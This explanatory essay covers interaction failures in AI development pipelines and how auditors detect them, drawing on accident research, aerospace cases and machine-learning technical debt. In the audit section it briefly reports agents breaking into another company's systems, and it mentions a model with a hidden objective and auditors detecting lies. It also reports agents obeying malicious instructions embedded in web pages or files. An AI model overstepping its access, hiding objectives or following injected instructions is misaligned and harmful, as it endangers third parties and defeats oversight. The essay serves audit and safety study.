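# Interaction failures in AI development and how auditors can find them

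## What an interaction failure is and what an auditor does

A large AI model is built from many separate pieces of work. Some people gather text, others train a model on it, others write tests, and others run the finished model for customers. Outside firms supply part of the data, and older models generate part of it. An interaction failure is a harm caused by the way these pieces fit together, even though each piece passes its own checks. Auditors, who examine work they did not do, are one way to find these failures, and their chances depend a good deal on what the developer lets them see.

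### How a large model is made

Most leading companies do not publish the details, so the fullest descriptions come from developers who publish nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

First, a data team collects web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific papers, removes what it judges unfit, and decides how much of each kind to use. Roughly 10 trillion of the K2 Team's tokens (words or fragments of words) were synthetic, meaning other AI models produced them.

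A pre-training team then has the model repeatedly guess the next token across the whole collection, which is 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2 model. This gives the model most of its knowledge. It also uses most of the computing power, so the team settles its main choices beforehand in small experiments. A shorter stage, mid-training, continues the same exercise on longer and more carefully chosen documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar division of work for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's developers put instructions and worked reasoning into the early data to prepare the model for later stages, so the people at one stage were already making choices on behalf of another.

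A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools. It usually starts with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score. That score is a reward signal, and developers commonly combine several. OpenAI said in 2025 that it draws reward signals from a variety of sources, and that its staff often test many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model and evaluating that model for launch. This process led to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company released and then withdrew.

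The K2 Team instead post-trained five copies of its largest model, one each for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then merged their parameters into a single model. The merging took minutes and kept most of what each copy had gained. The team then tested the merged model, found remaining gaps, such as unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents, and trained it once more to close them.

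Evaluation goes on throughout, to track progress and to catch anything that has got worse. The people who do it are often builders too. *K2-Horizon* lists twenty core contributors under evaluation, and twelve of them also appear under data or training. This overlap is ordinary in a research group and useful, because these people know where the weak spots are, but they are also likely to share the builders' assumptions.

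Senior managers usually make the launch decision, using test results that other people prepared. An engineering team then serves the model by writing the software that passes users' requests to it, adding standing instructions and filters, connecting tools, and often compressing the parameters to save memory. Compression can make the model perform differently than it did in testing. When the K2 Team cut its 3.7-billion-parameter model to roughly four bits per parameter, average accuracy fell by 6.9 points, while its 36-billion-parameter model did not lose any accuracy.

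The development pipeline is the whole chain from collecting data to running the model for users. A component is any part of the pipeline that someone can check alone, such as a dataset, a reward signal, a piece of software, a team, or a vendor. An interface is the point where one component hands something to another, together with the assumptions each side makes about the handoff. An interaction failure is a harmful result of how components combine that checks of each component alone would not have caught.

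### A score that two teams read differently

It takes little to cause an interaction failure. Suppose a data team builds a classifier that scores each document for harm from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful, and passes the documents on with these numbers in a column headed "score". A training team assumes the score measures quality and writes a sampler that picks documents in proportion to it.

For example, a dataset might have 10,000 documents, of which 200, or 2%, are harmful. The harmful ones score 0.9 and the other 9,800 score 0.05. If the training team samples in proportion to the score, the harmful documents carry a combined weight of 200 × 0.9 = 180, and the rest carry 9,800 × 0.05 = 490. The harmful share of the training data is 180 / (180 + 490), or about 27%. If the team had understood the score and sampled in proportion to one minus the score, the share would have dropped to about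 0.2%.

Both teams test their work, every test passes, and nothing crashes. The data team finds that its scores agree with human judgments. The training team confirms that the sampler picks a document scoring 0.9 eighteen times as often as one scoring 0.05, as the team intended.

If the data team made the classifier more accurate, the problem would get worse. With harmful documents scoring 0.99 and harmless ones 0.01, the same sampler would fill about two thirds of the training data with harmful text, and someone who tracked only the classifier's accuracy would think things had improved.

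This failure is easy to check for, since anyone who read twenty random documents from the sampled data could expect to find about five harmful ones. But the check covers the combined output of two teams, and neither team's job includes it. Tests of the finished model might also detect the damage, but only after the company had paid for the training run, and they wouldn't show that a column heading was the cause.

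Real pipelines have more filters than this, and the numbers here are chosen for easy arithmetic. The K2 Team's safety results show a component behaving differently when it is combined with others. As a chat model, the team's largest model averaged 0.976 out of 1 on 23 tests of refusing harmful requests. Connected to a browser, files and other tools, the same model fully refused 58.2% of 194 openly malicious requests. When the malicious instruction was inside a web page or file that the model read during an innocent task, it fully refused one time in forty. The chat and agent tests used different tasks and different judges, so the drop is not a clean measure of the tools' effect. Still, an auditor who had seen only the chat results would have greatly overestimated how often the agent would refuse.

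### Is it only a missing specification?

A sceptic can reply that the harm-score case is an ordinary bug that happens to sit between two teams. On this view, the only defect is that nobody wrote down that a high score means harm, and writing it down would remove the failure.

The sceptic is right about the repair. With a written definition, the training team could have fed its sampler a document known to be harmful, and its own test would have failed. So whether a failure counts as an interaction failure depends partly on the specifications and checks that existed at the time. A company that documents its interfaces well will turn some of its interaction failures into component failures, which are easier to find.

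The reply is much less useful to someone who has to find the problem before it does damage. A practical test for that person is whether checking any one part alone, against what that part was then supposed to do, would have caught the problem. In the harm-score case, no such check would have. If the classifier had instead wrongly given harmful documents a score of 0.05, the data team's comparison with human judgments would have exposed the error. That would be a component failure, even if the harm came to light three stages later. The test leaves room for hindsight, since after an accident almost anyone can think of a component check that would have helped. It works best when the examiner sticks to the specification as it stood and the checks that a competent team would have run against it.

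Safety engineers made this distinction long before large AI models existed. Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, that accidents can come from "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed". *STPA Primer* distinguishes these component interaction accidents from component failure accidents, in which one or more parts break. Thomas (2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *STPA Introduction*. The spacecraft fell to the surface at about 50 miles an hour after its software shut down the engines, as specified. The hardware, the software and the sequence of operations each matched their design. Here too, the missing requirement could be called a defect, but inspecting any of the three for faults would not have revealed it.

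Stopping at the single defect also risks what Thomas (2015), in teaching slides that credit Leveson, calls "root cause seduction", in which belief in one root cause gives people an illusion of control and they fix the symptom while the process that produced it continues. Renaming the column "harm_score" would fix the example above, but it wouldn't stop two teams from exchanging numbers without agreeing on what they mean.

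### Who audits, and what they can see

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination against stated claims or standards, by someone who did not do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) define it similarly. An audit also has a scope, which fixes the system or components it covers (*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, 2026). The scope can determine in advance whether the audit finds an interaction failure. If it lists the classifier and the sampler as separate items, an auditor can examine both carefully, pass both, and miss a failure in how they interact.

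Internal auditors work for the developer but separately from the people who build the system. They have the easiest access to code, data and colleagues, and they can step in before launch. Their weakness is credibility. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share internal findings with outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues hold that internal audit alone is not independent enough to assure the public. External auditors work for an outside body such as a specialist firm, a non-profit or a university. They are further removed from the developer, but they often rely on its goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

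Regulatory auditors act under a law. In the European Union, member states designate independent organisations called notified bodies to assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as biometric systems. These bodies examine technical documentation and risk management, and test the system against the legal requirements. Those requirements do not necessarily cover whether two teams understood a number in the same way.

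Black-box access lets an auditor send the model queries and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and the computations that produce its answers. Grey-box access falls between the two, but writers define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for records of the running service, such as logs, standing instructions and traces of tool use, without the model's parameters. An auditor looking for a fault at an interface would much prefer the second kind. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and internal test results. It is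 safer to state exactly what the auditor gets, and the harm-score example shows how much depends on that access.

| What the auditor can reach | What it could reveal about the misread score |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model produces harmful text more often than it should, for no visible reason |
| Model internals | Possibly firmer evidence of what the model learned, but not how the data came to be that way |
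| Records: code, data, documents, logs | The classifier's definition and the sampler's code side by side, and the harmful share of the sampled data |
| Staff | What each team believed the number meant |

Records are the most direct route when they exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers in a fast-moving industry often treat documentation as optional, which makes data from outside vendors especially hard for auditors to check. If nobody wrote an assumption down, an interview may be the only way to learn of it. Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews as a form of access, along with request tickets, approval emails and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. Walkthroughs are useful because they take the auditor across the interfaces in the same order as the work.

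Who gets which kind of access is fairly predictable. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns white-box access to internal teams, grey-box access to trusted outside auditors, and black-box access to independent researchers and ordinary users, with regulators between grey and white. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* instead treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, probably because it concerns regulators who arrive after an incident and need the developer's cooperation to see more than the outputs.

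There is still little evidence on how much access helps auditors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. Access to a model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who reported the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. More queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. The third task was detecting lies. All three tasks concern a model's own behaviour, and the study did not vary access to training data, documentation or logs, so it provides little evidence on how to find a misread score. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's parameters and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could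 only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the parameters and the data, the exercise does not show how much the data contributed.

An outside auditor may get far less than any of these schemes suggest. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and, according to Goyal and colleagues, could not query the main model involved.

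## Accident research turns from broken parts to interactions, 1984 to 2012

For most of the twentieth century, engineers explained an accident as a chain of events that began with a broken part or a human mistake and ended in a loss. To prevent accidents, they made parts more reliable and added backups, so that several things would have to go wrong together. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) says that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. One such tool, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), starts with the ways each part can fail and works forward to their effects.

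In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson grants that the approach suits simple machinery but argues that reliability and safety are different properties. A valve is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, which an engineer can check by examining the valve. Its safety depends on the plant around it, so the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

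Leveson's example is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers were told to make the computer leave every control where it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. Once, when catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer was starting to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

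### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where over half of the reactor core melted. In *Normal accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies with two characteristics, no matter how good the people who run them are.

The first is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It grows when parts sit close together, share a supply or feed back on each other, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. The second is tight coupling, which means there is little slack. Steps cannot wait or change order, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. In a system with both properties, the effects of an unexpected interaction can spread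 before anyone understands it.

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, sorts systems by the two characteristics. Four of the examples show how they combine.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: a failure spreads, but people can understand it | Nuclear plant: a failure spreads in ways that people do not understand |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end | University: surprises are common, but there is time and there are substitutes |

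The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could have handled any of them separately, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do, and this made the accident worse. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could make the instrument readings misleading, or that the zirconium in the core could react with water.

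Designers miss such cases because there are too many combinations of parts to check. A plant with 1,000 parts has 1,000 possible single failures but about 41 billion possible combinations of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, and nobody knows beforehand which ones are dangerous. Designers can rule out most of them because the parts never affect each other, but interactive complexity makes it hard to tell which parts do.

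Perrow argued that safeguards can create new kinds of accident, because an alarm or a backup is one more part with its own connections. Leveson gives an example from flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft, which carried two versions of its control software to protect against software errors. All the software problems in those tests came from the added system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

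Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and there is no time to consult, but complexity requires local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He found no clear way to have both, and concluded that society should abandon, sharply scale back or redesign some systems with catastrophic potential.

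Perrow's claim is narrower than his book's title suggests. He says that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. He considers ordinary component failures far more common than system accidents. The theory is hard to test because it predicts rare accidents without specifying a rate, so a meltdown and twenty years without an accident fit it about equally well.

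Perrow's theory is still useful for deciding where an auditor should spend time. Places where many parts interact and nobody can pause the process deserve the most attention, and auditors should examine safety devices as possible causes of accidents. Perrow also complains that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident, without visiting plants that had the same conditions and no accident. An auditor with access to several similar projects can make that comparison.

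### The high-reliability reply and Sagan's test

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others instead studied organisations that run hazardous systems with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and asked what those organisations did well. Perrow summarises their answer as training, learning from experience, and making safety a goal at every level. If they are right, complexity and coupling make a system harder to run safely but do not make serious accidents inevitable.

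Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in 1993 using accidents and near misses in the United States' nuclear weapons system. This was a fair place to look for high reliability, since few organisations have a stronger reason to avoid accidents. Sagan found the high-reliability account inadequate. Training was ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew counterproductive lessons from them. He attributed much of this to the limits of people's reasoning under uncertainty and to groups protecting their own interests. In later work he argued that redundancy may do more harm than good.

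This summary of the contest comes from Perrow, who took one side in it. None of those accidents caused a nuclear explosion, and a high-reliability researcher could count that as a success. Still, Sagan's cases weaken the inference that an organisation with a clean record is one that learns. To find out whether a company learns, an auditor should trace what changed after a few past incidents, since a training log shows only that people attended.

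### Leveson's theory of control

Leveson credits Perrow with the term "system accident" but uses it differently. Perrow's system accidents begin with several failures, perhaps small, that interact. Leveson classes those as component failure accidents and uses "system accident" only for cases like the English reactor.

Her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents through constraints rather than chains of events. A constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. In the reactor, water had to flow to the condenser whenever catalyst was flowing in, so the software always had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. On this view, the accident happened because nobody had translated the safety constraint into that software requirement.

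Something has to enforce each constraint, and Leveson calls it a controller. It may be a computer, a person or an organisation, and it needs four things:

- a goal, such as keeping the temperature within limits
- a way to act on the process
- feedback about the state of the process
- a model of the process, meaning its beliefs about the current state and how that state can change

Control can break down because the controller gives a wrong command, because something garbles a correct one, or because feedback is missing or false. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, the control panel indicated that a valve had moved when the wiring could detect only whether power had reached it. This gave the operators a wrong model of the plant, and sensible decisions based on that model were dangerous.

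A 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, involved a mismatch of this kind. The pilots had clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked "R". They typed R into the flight computer, where R meant a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the crash, from a hurried captain to the lack of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each accounts for the events, and she suspects that which one an investigator chooses depends more on the investigator than on the crash.

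STAMP applies the same loop to institutions. Legislators constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and managers constrain engineers, while reports and test results travel back up. One hierarchy governs development and another governs operation, and the developers have to tell the operators how they assumed people would use the product. Before the Challenger disaster, managers had data from earlier launches on damage to the rubber seals and warnings from engineers about cold weather, but they did not properly take account of either when deciding to launch. Controls can also weaken without any single bad decision. At Bhopal, cost cutting removed refrigeration, delayed maintenance and shrank the workforce, until any slight error could start a major accident.

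Leveson developed the theory at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and the hazard analysis method STPA builds on it. She is more hopeful than Perrow, who thinks people will always fail to foresee some combinations. She thinks engineers can identify the constraints that matter and design controls for them. Past accidents are weak evidence of whether engineers can do this, because the constraints are easier to see in hindsight. Constraints that analysts found in advance and other methods missed would be better evidence.

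An auditor can use the theory without settling that dispute. For each serious hazard, the auditor writes down the constraint meant to prevent it, finds out who or what enforces that constraint, and asks what assumptions this controller relies on about the process and how a false one would be corrected. If two teams each name the other as the enforcer, the auditor has found a gap in enforcement before anything has gone wrong.

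### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it arrived at Mars. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. The official account is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its single solar panel gradually made the wheels spin faster, so it periodically fired small thrusters to slow them. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out the trajectory.

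The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the file contained pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 100 pound-seconds is about 445 newton-seconds. The navigation software processed it as 100 newton-seconds, and it underestimated every push by the same factor of about 4.45.

Each firing of the thrusters caused a small error, but they fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The navigators had assumed that the spacecraft resembled an earlier one with symmetrical panels. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter over every day to cancel the effect of the sunlight, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

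The navigators also had poor feedback. For four months, formatting errors made the files unusable, so they worked from emails announcing each firing. Within a week of getting usable files in April 1999, they could see that something was wrong. But their radio measurements only detected motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to it. They discussed the discrepancies by email instead of using the formal system for reporting anomalies. The spacecraft was also sending back its own calculations, in the correct units, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch.

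The spacecraft was meant to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. During the last week the estimated altitude fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but had not prepared one. Later reconstruction put the true altitude at 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres the spacecraft needed to survive.

This loss does not quite meet the definition of an interaction failure, though people often cite it as the classic case of two teams whose work did not fit together. The ground software broke its own specification, which nobody enforced, and checking the program against that document would have caught the error. The investigators found no sign of an end-to-end test of the software, and noted that the navigators had joined shortly before launch and taken no part in testing it. In *Mars Climate Orbiter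 Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, SpaceRef's reprint of the official press release, NASA says the problem "was not the error" but the failure of systems engineering and of internal checks to detect it. The interactions explain why a unit error became fatal, since the same mistake would have pushed the spacecraft much less far off course with symmetrical panels or the daily turn.

### Integration audits, and how the 737 MAX passed

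Aerospace companies audited how parts fit together well before Perrow wrote. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) traces these system integration audits to the 1960s. Auditors typically look for steps that happen in the wrong order, safety margins that shrink when someone adds or removes a component, faults that are never reported to the people who need to know, and unexpected outputs from inputs nobody planned for.

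The auditors must be independent and external, and must follow a systematic, traceable process under a standard or certification framework. They must also test at the level where the fault would occur, so a claim about the whole aircraft needs evidence from the whole aircraft. Davis and colleagues looked for similar work on AI and found 58 relevant documents after screening 4,259. About two thirds of the 58 proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one.

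Boeing's 737 MAX went through aerospace certification, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the tail's stabiliser to bring the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

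On both fatal flights, one sensor gave a false high reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that on the first flight the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but they switched off the electric control of the stabiliser and landed.

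So a part did fail, and ordinary fail-safe design alone might have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that MCAS did not compare sensors or limit its authority in proportion to the hazard. But the false reading that triggered MCAS also made the captain's control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings. To test how pilots would cope, Boeing had moved the stabiliser directly in a simulator, without simulating a bad sensor, so the test pilots faced the nose-down movement without the alarms that came with it in the accidents. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. It rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

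Boeing also changed MCAS during development, deciding in 2016 to extend it from high-speed turns to low speeds. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) records that the safety assessment stopped at revision C of the requirements, while the aircraft flew with revision E. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the assessment. NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the rating, while JATR found no documented safety analysis beyond revision C. Even if the re-evaluation was thorough, the simulator tests still did not include a faulty sensor.

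A separate Boeing analysis of combined failures had considered losing one sensor while the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not redo the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing overlooked the case of a single false reading, which had become more dangerous because MCAS now acted on it.

All three audit conditions (independence, traceability and the level of testing) were weak. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, including approval of MCAS safety documents that the FAA had at first kept for itself. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. JATR notes that delegation is common worldwide and does not by itself compromise safety, but concludes that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Traceability was weak because MCAS was described across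 several documents, and Boeing recorded assumptions separately from the requirements that depended on them. Testing also fell short because nobody had assessed MCAS as one complete function.

Management also contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". By the standard Perrow applied to Challenger, the crashes were avoidable rather than "normal" accidents.

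Boeing and the FAA had followed the main rule for modified aircraft, which required them to assess the changed areas and whatever the changes affected, but not every interaction across the aircraft. Members of the panel recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft, with effort proportional to the change's impact. Someone would still have to judge that impact before the analysis was done, and Boeing's engineers had not regarded MCAS as new or novel, partly because a version was already flying on a military tanker.

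## Machine learning engineers find the same problem in data pipelines, 2014 to 2022

Boeing and the FAA followed a rule that assumes engineers can tell which parts of a system a change affects. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning makes this much harder, because a learned model has few internal boundaries to contain a change. They made the argument at a workshop in 2014 and at greater length in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

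Technical debt is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. Programmers who skip tests or leave dead code in place finish sooner, but later changes take longer. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems carry this debt plus another kind, which comes from how the parts depend on one another and is hard to see in any single piece of code. They also complained that these systems pass plain numbers around without recording what the numbers mean, which is how the harm score in the earlier example went wrong.

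### Changing anything changes everything

In well-organised software, a programmer can rewrite the inside of a function without disturbing the rest of the program, as long as the function still returns the same results. The parts of a learned model can't be isolated in this way. During training, the weight on each input depends on all the others, so changing one input can alter the best way to use the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They apply the principle to inputs, training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data.

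Suppose a company trains a model to predict delivery times by combining two estimates, A and B, from separate teams. Both are exact on dry days. On rainy days A is 8 minutes too high and B is 8 minutes too low. The model learns to average the two, which gives the right time in all weather. For a rainy delivery that takes 40 minutes, it computes 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 32 = 40.

Team A then fixes its rain problem, and the error in its own tests falls from 8 minutes to zero. But the combined model now computes 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 32 = 36, which is 4 minutes too low on every rainy day. Retraining would fix this by shifting all the weight to A, even though B has not changed. Testing either estimate alone would not reveal the problem, but running the combined model on last month's rainy deliveries would.

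Now suppose nobody retrains the model, and a second team, which uses its predictions in another app, adds 4 minutes when it rains. That works until the first team retrains the model, which makes the first team's predictions exact and the second team's 4 minutes too high. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of models that each correct the one before a correction cascade. It can end in deadlock, where improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They recommend giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

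The first team could have warned the second if it had known the second team existed. Teams often don't know who uses their model's predictions, because models write them to shared files or logs, and engineers with a deadline use whatever signal is handy. Someone who uses the predictions without telling the team that runs the model is an undeclared consumer. Undeclared consumers can also create unplanned feedback loops, in which a model's output eventually influences its own input. Access restrictions help because people have to ask before they can use the predictions.

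All of this came from experience at one company, without counts or experiments. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, classes the paper as a conceptual essay. Other researchers have tried to measure debt by searching code for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 projects built on large language models with 159 older machine learning projects and 159 ordinary software projects. About 4% of comments admitted debt in both the language-model and the machine learning projects. In the language-model projects, programmers eventually removed about half of these comments, but only 4.2% of those marking the first debt in a file.

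These figures are rough, since 44% of a sample of 377 comments flagged by the detection software were false alarms. The method also tends to miss undeclared consumers, because a team cannot write comments about users it doesn't know about. It does show where some newer debt occurs. *PromptDebt* (2025), which covers 93,142 files, identifies prompt configuration as the main source of debt specific to language models.

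*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) comes closer to testing correction cascades. It studied a customer-service agent made of four language-model steps, which rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. To find which step contributed most to failures, Yoon and Kim replaced each step's output in turn with a stronger model's answer and re-ran the later steps. The tool-choosing step contributed most. They then added five worked corrections to that step's prompt and tested the agent on 111 new tasks. Performance got significantly worse with two of the three language models they tried and barely changed with the third. Adding corrections to the first step gave better results than adding them to the tool-choosing step, significantly so for the same two models.

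Yoon and Kim suggest that the later steps had adapted to the usual mistakes of the tool-choosing step, much as the second delivery team adapted to the first. One of their results casts some doubt on this. The corrections had harmed two models, including GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o mini's results improved a great deal when it was given the right tool choice directly. If the reply-writing step had depended on mistakes, right answers should have harmed its results too, so the corrections may have made the tool choices worse. Either way, a developer who repairs the weakest step needs to re-run the whole chain to find out whether the repair helped.

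Facts stored inside one language model can also be entangled. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) maps clusters of facts with overlapping internal representations in three models, and reports that editing one fact in a cluster is likely to disturb many others.

### Data cascades

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied projects whose data came from places such as clinics, farms and roads, whereas a large software company generates much of its own data. In mid-2020 they interviewed 53 AI practitioners, of whom 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The largest group worked on health, and others worked on farming, lending, public safety and wildlife protection.

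A data cascade is a series of compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm later in the pipeline. Ninety-two percent of the practitioners reported at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. Sambasivan and colleagues grouped the cascades by what triggered them.

| What set off the cascade | Share of practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the physical world | 54.7% | Weather moved a roadside camera slightly, and the model failed to detect traffic violations |
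| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicted where poachers would strike from data that left out most attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field workers forgot to reset an app, which then recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators changed the format of medical robotics data without understanding its context, and the project lost four months of data |

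Cascades of the first kind took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and nearly always came to light after deployment. One reason is that developers had no direct measure of data quality. They relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which could look excellent when the training data was unrealistically clean. For example, some teams used spotless images to train models to detect eye disease, and the models then missed the disease when an image had small specks of dust on it.

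The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who remembered a cascade. They were recruited partly through professional networks and interviewed about data problems, so the figure does not estimate how many AI projects suffer one. Some of the cases are ordinary component failures, such as the hourly gaps in the field workers' app data, which anyone who checked the timestamps would have seen. The long delays are more useful to an auditor, because they mean a system that runs well for its first year may still contain a serious data problem.

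More recent work extends the concern from projects to supply chains. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that effects compound across components from several companies, none of which has complete knowledge or control, and that neither an audit of the underlying model nor one of the final application can fully capture them. The paper does not count how often audits fall short in this way. Faults can also spread through synthetic training data.

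### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models with equal scores on such a test can behave quite differently elsewhere. They call a pipeline underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on the test. Choices that seem unimportant then determine which model the developer gets.

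One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only the difference between the two terms, so β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks perfectly, with cases doubling about every three and a half days, and a test on more data from those weeks could not tell them apart. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 5%.

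To see whether this happens in large neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated images.

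The average fell by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. An auditor who tested any one of them on pixelated images would have found this large drop, which was the most important fact. The spread among the copies also depended on the kind of damage, and was only 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness. So underspecification adds to the more familiar problem that models do worse on unfamiliar data, by an amount that varies from case to case.

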